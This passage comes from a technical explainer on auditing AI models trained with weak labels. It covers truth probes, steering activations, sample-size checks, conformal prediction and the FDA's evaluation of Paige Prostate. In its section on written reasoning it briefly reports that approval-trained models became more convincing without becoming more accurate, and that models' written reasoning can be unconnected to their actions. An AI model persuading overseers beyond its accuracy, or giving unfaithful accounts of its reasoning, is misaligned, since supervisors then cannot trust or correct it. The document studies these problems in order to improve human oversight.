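To test whether other features obscure the truth, the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. When they added a remark that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Other prompts asked whether public statements, including politicians', were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

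An auditor can repeat the professor test without knowing any of the correct answers. If exactly one answer in each pair is right and the professor chooses at random, he is right about half the time. Suppose the method picks his answer on 70% of pairs. He is right on only about 50%, so the method must have picked his answer on at least about 20% of pairs where he was wrong. Its accuracy on these prompts therefore can't exceed about 80%. The test gives no lower limit on accuracy, and it covers only the features that somebody thinks to add.

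The next problem is unbalanced data. A company looking for malicious computer commands may have thousands of harmless examples and hardly any attacks. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUC above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, because it never used the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

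Contrast-consistent search may fail when every claim in the training data is true. Every "yes" version is then true and every "no" version false, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in the final word. The probe did get worse on maths problems when all the training solutions were correct, but it did as well as usual or better when all of them were incorrect. The explanation is therefore incomplete, because it implies that the probe should have got worse in both cases.

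The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ stands for the scores on maths, $P$ for those on politics, and $\mu$ for the average of each. If the two sets of scores are spread out equally around the same average, the result is 50%. If the variance of the political scores is only a sixteenth as large, it is 94%. Some methods reached an AUC above 0.8 on the maths, but every method that worked without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%. They were roughly as confident about opinions as about arithmetic.

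The researchers tried to improve the results by combining up to 256 probes, either by letting them vote or by giving more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons. This made the results more robust to some distracting features. On the political statements, for example, only combinations of probes followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning. But no method, combined or single, reliably passed all the tests. As with combinations of verifiers, voting can't remove a bias that most of the probes share.

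Canavan and colleagues did not test internal coherence maximization itself. They used bootstrapped prompting instead, which takes less compute and which earlier work had found about as accurate, so their results are only indirect evidence against the coherence method. They also left out methods that retrain the model, and they acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial. Even so, the tests are a good reason not to assume that 91% on TruthfulQA carries over to a task that nobody can check. A method that relies on the wrong feature still produces coherent labels, so the company would get no warning.

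### What internal evidence adds

The best case for looking inside a model comes from chess, where a program plays better than any human. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schut and colleagues, who used concept vectors to find new chess concepts that human players could learn. Reportedly, the concepts came from the program AlphaZero and the players were grandmasters. If a supervisor can learn what the model has learned, she can judge some of its outputs for herself. Chess suits this approach unusually well, because a teacher can test whether players choose better moves in positions they haven't seen. The boiler company could do something similar if what its technicians learned from the model helped them find faults that they could confirm by opening the boiler.

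Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had much less success using internal evidence to correct a model directly. They gave language models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The team then tried to change the activations so that the model's answers would reflect this information.

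| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard-related features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

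Steerling-8B is a model built to pass its calculations through named medical concepts, but changing the relevant concepts helped no more than changing random ones. The last two rows show the strongest settings, which moved activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. Even the best result left 76% of the misses uncorrected, and it may overstate the benefit because the team calculated the direction from the same hazards they tested it on.

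Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUC, which is a different quantity. The gap is also partly an artefact of the program that checked the answers, which searched for keywords and missed phrases such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version of the program put the detection rate at 73%, which suggests that the model had detected about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

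Part of the probe's success may also come from writing style. One doctor invented half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients. The invented half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only told the two sources apart would have an AUC of 0.83. The study's probe did better, so it probably found some medical information.

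More generally, a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared language models' results in games with the results they could have achieved by acting on the beliefs a probe had read out. The models' actual results were worse, and the same gap appeared when the models had put their beliefs into words.

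The chess and hospital results are compatible. In chess, people learned something from the model and could test what they had learned on new positions. In the hospital study, the probe learned from doctors' judgements, and the hard part was making the model use what the probe found. For the boiler company, training a probe on the technicians' guesses would mostly teach it to predict those guesses. A probe trained on boilers whose faults a later inspection had confirmed could be useful, if only for flagging cases where its prediction differs from the model's answer.

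### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor who can't judge the answer may try to judge the steps instead. This works when she can check each step on its own, as in arithmetic, or when a step cites a pressure reading that she can take herself. The written steps are less reliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

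*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that replacing part of the reasoning text, or inserting a single suggestion, strongly changed which action a model preferred. But in three cases the researchers examined, a model correctly wrote that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* cites earlier findings that models' accounts of themselves can be plausible but causally unconnected to the computation behind the answer.

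Fluent reasoning can make supervision worse. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which training on human approval made language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. A supervisor who knows less than the model would struggle to notice this problem.

She can still test a particular explanation. If the boiler model's explanation for a suspected valve fault is that the pressure fell overnight, she can edit the note to record constant pressure and run the model again. If the new output still identifies the valve and cites a fall in pressure, the explanation is false for the edited note, and she has reason to doubt it for the original. If the diagnosis changes, the pressure reading probably mattered, but only opening the boiler will show whether the valve was at fault.

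## Deciding which outputs to use and which to send to a person

An audit gives the property company error rates and a list of known weaknesses, but the company still has to decide what to do with each new report. A common rule is to act on an output when the network's confidence is above a threshold and send everything else to a person.

### How many outputs to check before accepting the rest

Suppose the network labels 60,000 reports harmless with a confidence of at least 99%, and the company wants to close them without anyone reading them. The safety officer first checks $n$ of these reports, drawn at random. The formula for testing a program on random inputs applies here too. If 2% of the 60,000 were wrong, her chance of finding no errors would first fall below 5% at $n = 149$:

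$$0.98^{148} = 0.0503, \qquad 0.98^{149} = 0.0493$$

If 149 outputs are checked and none is wrong, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of all outputs are wrong. For any other small error rate $p$, this takes roughly $3/p$ checked outputs without an error.

Whether a 2% error rate is good enough depends on the consequences of an error. Here, that rate would still allow almost 1,200 overlooked safety faults. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the reports are wrong, the officer would have to read 2,995 without finding an error, which would take her about 300 hours at six minutes each.

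Good networks often fail the test with 149 outputs, because a single error is enough. A larger sample can allow for one or two errors and support the same claim:

| Errors allowed | Outputs to check | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |

The company has to choose a row before the officer starts reading. If it plans for 149 reports and extends the sample to 236 after she finds an error, it gives a bad network two chances to pass. Trying several confidence thresholds also gives it extra chances. One valid approach is to fix the order of the thresholds in advance, test the strictest first, and stop at the first one that fails.

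The threshold can also be based on costs. If reading a report costs £5 and an overlooked fault costs £2,000 on average, a person should read every report with more than a 0.25% chance of describing a fault. This assumes that the reader would catch the fault and that the network's probabilities are accurate. A stricter threshold won't remove mistakes that the network learned from its rules, because the network may assign them very high confidence, but the officer's random check can find them.

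### Conformal prediction

For tasks with several possible answers, conformal prediction returns a set of answers that has a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, describe the standard procedure. Suppose another of the company's networks sorts reports into gas fault, electrical fault, water fault and no fault. The company takes $n$ labelled reports that it didn't use for training and calculates a score $s(x,y)$ for each, which is high when the network finds label $y$ implausible. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the label. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, and the set for a new report $X$ contains every label that scores no higher:

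$$C(X) = \{y : s(X,y) \le \hat q\}, \qquad P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 calibration reports and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new report comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If $\hat q = 0.85$, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A report that the network rates 55% gas, 30% electrical, 10% water and 5% no fault would get the set "gas or electrical".

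The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets. But the guaranteed coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new reports. With any one sample of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

The guarantee covers all the sets together, so accepting the sets that contain one answer and sending the others to a person can still let many errors through. Suppose 60% of reports get two answers and those sets always include the right one, while the other 40% get a single answer that is right 75% of the time. Overall coverage is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 90\%$, which meets the guarantee, but a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. The company still has to check a random sample of the single answers before relying on them.

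A 90% guarantee can also hold overall while coverage of rare faults is poor. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) gives a version that calculates a separate threshold for each label. Its guarantee then holds within each label, but only for the labels in the calibration data, which may be wrong.

### What weak labels do to the guarantee

Suppose the company calibrates with weak labels $\tilde Y$ and 8% of them are wrong. The guarantee then says that the set contains the *weak* label at least 90% of the time. When the set contains the weak label and that label is right, the set also contains the truth. It can therefore miss the truth only if it misses the weak label or the weak label is wrong:

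$$P(Y \notin C) \le P(\tilde Y \notin C) + P(\tilde Y \ne Y) \le 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18$$

The company can be sure of only 82% coverage for the truth. Coverage can be this low if the 8% of reports with wrong weak labels all involve smoke stains that the rules label "electrical fault", and the network has learned to do the same. The set for each of these reports may then contain only the wrong answer. The sets can also miss the truth on another 10% of reports, all with correct weak labels.

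To guarantee that the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, the company could calibrate for 98% coverage of the weak labels, which would make the sets larger. Einbinder and colleagues give a correction of this kind, but their printed formula adds the error rate to $\alpha$ when it should subtract it. The company also has to know the error rate of the weak labels. If an expert finds 8 wrong labels among 100, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 15%. At 15%, calibrating for 90% coverage of the weak labels guarantees only 75% coverage of the true labels.

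Random mistakes usually do less harm and can even raise coverage. A randomly chosen wrong label tends to look implausible to the network, which pushes up the threshold and enlarges the sets. Suppose that a share $\epsilon$ of the labels are replaced by random draws from all $K$ classes, and that the sets contain $m$ labels on average. Then

$$\text{coverage of the truth} = \frac{\text{coverage of the weak label} - \epsilon\, m/K}{1-\epsilon}$$

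With ten classes, two labels per set and $\epsilon = 0.05$, 90% coverage of the weak label means 93.7% coverage of the true label. This agrees with a simulation in which Einbinder and colleagues got about 94%. They found a similar effect on real photographs, where one annotator's labels differed from the majority vote of about 50 people on roughly 5% of the images. Calibrating on that annotator's labels for 90% coverage gave about 93% coverage of the majority vote.

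But coverage fell below the target when the simulated mistakes labelled the rarest class as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels, apart from pathological cases. This seems too optimistic for weak supervision, because labelling rules make systematic mistakes by design. They also say that such mistakes are not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator may mark a rare abnormal case as normal.

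*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold from noisy labels when the noise level is known. The method assumes that, for a given true label, mistakes don't depend on the input, which is not true of keyword rules. Calibrating on a hundred or so expert labels would be safer than using this correction.

### How the FDA evaluated Paige Prostate

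In September 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer on scanned slides of prostate biopsies. If it flags a slide as suspicious, it marks the most suspicious point. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes the software as a network trained with multiple instance learning.

According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the developers trained the network on 33,543 slide images from one US site. They took each slide's label, "benign" or "cancer", from the pathologists' diagnostic report. These labels were weak because they came from reports and covered whole slides. The developers trained and tested the network on different patients.

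The standalone test measured the software's accuracy without a pathologist's help. It used 728 slides from different patients, 311 with cancer and 417 benign. Sensitivity, the share of cancer slides the software classified correctly, was 94.5% (91.4% to 96.6%). Specificity, the share of benign slides it classified correctly, was 94.0% (91.3% to 95.9%).

The sensitivity figure counts a cancer slide as correct only if the software's marked point fell close enough to an area that at least two of three pathologists had outlined as cancer. The pathologists outlined the cancer on sections of the slides without seeing the software's results. The software called 9 of the 311 cancer slides benign and marked the wrong place on another 8, so it recognised 97.1% of the cancer slides and marked the right place on 97.4% of those. The point is therefore usually a good place to look, but these results don't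 show that the tissue there drove the network's decision.

The test showed that the software could detect cancer on slides from many laboratories, but the final diagnoses, even for slides from 217 outside sites, came from the same site as the training labels. If that site's pathologists habitually missed some form of cancer, the network could learn to miss it too, and the test would count the mistake as correct. The three pathologists' outlines gave a partly independent check on the cancer labels, but the results don't include a similar check on the benign labels.

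The mixture of slides also differed from that in ordinary practice. About half of the cancer slides had tumours of 0.5 mm or less, which probably made the test harder. But 43% of the slides had cancer, which made positive results look more reliable. About 92% of the slides that the software flagged as suspicious contained cancer. If only one slide in ten had cancer, about 64% of the flagged slides would contain it, given the same performance.

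The software wrongly flagged 8.1% of benign slides from outside sites and 3.3% of those from the internal site. According to the summary, blurred scans, pen marks and other artefacts caused these false alarms. A separate test used three scanners on 36 benign slides and 35 cancer slides. The software was right on all three scans for every cancer slide but for only 30 of the benign ones. The error counts for each scanner imply that its verdict on each of the other six changed between scanners.

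In the reader study, 16 pathologists judged 527 slides, 171 with cancer and 356 benign. Each pathologist read a slide unaided and then immediately read it again with the software's result. "Cancer" and "defer for more information" both counted as positive.

| | Unaided | With the software | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | +7.3 points (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | +1.1 points (−0.7 to 3.4) |

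The software helped pathologists detect cancer on more slides without a significant change in specificity. Gains in sensitivity ranged from 0.6 to 24 percentage points, averaging 2.9 for the two specialists and 8.0 for the 14 generalists.

Most of the gain came from pathologists deferring more of the cancer slides. On average, a pathologist changed about 13 of the 171 cancer slides from "no cancer" to a positive answer, and about four fifths of those changes were to "defer". Deferring is still useful because a deferred slide gets further tests. But some of the gain may have come from reading the slides twice, since no group of pathologists reread them without the software.

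The study also didn't show how much patients would benefit. The pathologists couldn't order the special stains they would normally use in doubtful cases. A patient often has 12 to 14 biopsies, and cancer that a pathologist misses on one may be obvious on another. According to the summary, the benefit per patient will therefore probably be substantially smaller than 7.3%. The FDA also pointed out in its announcement that the study didn't evaluate the effect on patients' final diagnoses.

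The FDA's rule for using the software reflects these limits. A pathologist must read the whole slide before looking at the software's result, and must not use that result as the primary diagnosis. No confidence threshold exempts a slide from the pathologist's review.

### What has changed since 2021

Another 2021 study, *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, tested a bolder rule, under which nobody needed to review tissue further if the software called it benign. Among 100 consecutive patients, the software missed no one with cancer. But the 95% interval for the share of benign results that were correct ran from 91% to 100%, which implies that only about 40 patients had a benign result. Showing an error rate below 2% would take 149.

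*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, May 2026) provided evidence on patients from the software's use at three NHS hospitals in England. In one phase, pathologists at two of the hospitals recorded a diagnosis before they saw the software's output. Seeing it led to changes for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). For 5 patients (1.3%), the change might have affected treatment or monitoring, though with so few cases the true share of such patients could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3%.

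Only two of the 21 changes concerned whether the patient had cancer or suspicious tissue. The other 19 altered the cancer's grade, which the FDA had not authorised the software to assess. In 10 of those 19, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's first grade nor the software's. The software seems to have helped in these cases by prompting a second look.

The hospitals also ordered fewer special stains once pathologists could use the software throughout, and one hospital reported its results about 30 hours faster on average. Both comparisons were with an earlier period, so other changes could have contributed. The software's accuracy is harder to judge from this study, because pathologists made the reference diagnosis after seeing its output. Some of the researchers worked for Paige.

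The unaided diagnoses may not have been fully independent of the software either. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area but initially called the case benign, partly because they expected the software to flag the area if it needed testing. The software did flag it, and the final diagnosis was cancer. People may read less cautiously when they know a second check is coming, which would make the software look more useful than it is.

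The product has also changed. *The landmark journey of Paige Prostate* (Yousfi and Retamero, 2026) reports that it received European certification in 2025 for detecting cancer, grading it and finding it around nerves. In the United States, grading and finding cancer around nerves remain for research use only. The European certificate covers four scanner models, whereas the 2021 US authorisation covered one. Tempus, a US health technology company, bought Paige for $81.25 million in August 2025, according to HLTH's *Tempus Announces the Acquisition of Paige* (2025).

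Yousfi and Retamero, who work for Tempus, report that the software cut cancer detection errors by 70%. The figure comes from a published analysis of the original reader study, in which the share of cancer slides that pathologists missed fell from 11.3% to 3.4%. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* gives the number of biopsies as 610, the total before the FDA's analysis excluded 83 slides to avoid counting patients more than once. The 70% reduction was measured on a set of slides with many tiny tumours, so a hospital would not necessarily make 70% fewer wrong diagnoses.

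### Whether explanations help the person who decides

When a model sends a case to a person, it may also show a heatmap or other explanation. Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the person accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

Explanations can help a reviewer catch more of a model's errors and still make her decisions worse overall, if they also lead her to overrule more correct outputs. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. Without explanations, the reviewer overrules 30 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the right ones, which leaves 910 correct decisions. With explanations, she becomes more sceptical and overrules 50 wrong outputs and 60 right ones, which leaves 890.

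Nicolson studied this with sonographers who estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The model explained its estimates by comparing parts of each image with prototypes, or typical examples. The explanations could reduce both trust and performance when they didn't match how the sonographers made their own decisions, and opinions about their usefulness split into two camps. Nicolson measured trust with questionnaires but also measured reliance, meaning how far people actually moved towards the model's answer:

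$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A sonographer who first says 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 22 and settles on 21 has given that estimate a weight of 0.5. Relying more on the model helps only when its estimate is closer to the truth than hers, so a hospital should measure accuracy as well as trust.

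*A Weakly Supervised Deep Learning Model and Human–Machine Fusion for Accurate Grading* (2023) reports a more encouraging result for kidney cancer. Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained a network on slide-level grades and tested it with two pathologists on 445 slides from 188 patients. Both pathologists graded the slides five times unaided and then five times with the network's diagnoses and attention heatmaps.

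| | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee pathologist | 73.7% | 78.7% |
| Expert pathologist | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Network alone | 77.1% | – |

Both pathologists improved, but the study can't show whether the heatmaps helped, because they were always shown with the network's diagnoses. Copying those diagnoses and ignoring the heatmaps would have raised the trainee's accuracy to 77.1%, most of the way to the 78.7% the trainee reached with both. The pathologists had also seen every slide five times before getting any help. The trainee's 78.7% was still below the expert's unaided 82.4%, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that a trainee could reach expert level with the network.

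A better test would randomly assign each case to be read with no help, with the network's answer alone, or with the answer and a heatmap. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the heatmap. Researchers should report results separately for cases the network gets right and cases it gets wrong, and include enough wrong answers to see whether the heatmap helps people notice errors. The kidney study had only two pathologists, so it is also hard to tell how far its result would apply to others.

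### What to monitor after release

An audit applies to a particular version of a model, used on particular kinds of input by particular people. According to the FDA's decision summary, the tested version of Paige Prostate will stay locked, so it won't keep learning from new cases. This makes the original tests easier to interpret, but a hospital's scanners, staining methods and patients can still change.

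The easiest things to monitor need no expert labels. They include the share of outputs that the model flags, the share above the confidence threshold, how often labelling rules conflict, and how often people overrule the model. If the property company receives 2,000 new reports a month and the network normally flags 12% of them, the monthly figure will usually vary by chance between about 10.6% and 13.4%. If it rises to 16%, someone should read some of the flagged reports to find out why.

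The company should also keep checking a random sample of the outputs that it accepts automatically. Suppose the officer reads 50 of them a month, and the company starts a new audit if she finds at least 5 errors among the 150 she reads in a quarter. If the true error rate is 1%, about 2% of quarters will produce a false alarm. If the rate rises to 5%, she has an 87% chance of detecting the increase in a full quarter at that rate. The company should still investigate every serious error, such as an overlooked gas leak, immediately, whatever the quarterly count.

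Some changes should trigger a new audit without waiting for errors:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New network version, prompt or confidence threshold | A fresh random sample of outputs, including the release test |
| New scanner, laboratory, building type or language | A separate sample from the new source |
| New definition of a fault or disease | The expert labels, the labelling rules and then the network |
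| New role, such as letting benign results skip review | The error rate among outputs that nobody would read |
| New way of showing results to users | People's decisions with and without the change |

Paige Prostate's test results suggest more specific warning signs. A hospital could track false alarms separately for each scanner and for slides with blur or pen marks. It could also rescan a few slides each month and count how often the model's output changes, which needs no new diagnoses.

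If a hospital trains the next version of a model on diagnostic reports that pathologists wrote with the current version's help, the current version's mistakes can return as training labels. The hospital should record which diagnoses involved the model and set aside a random sample of cases for pathologists to read without it. Those cases can also serve as the audit sample for the new version.
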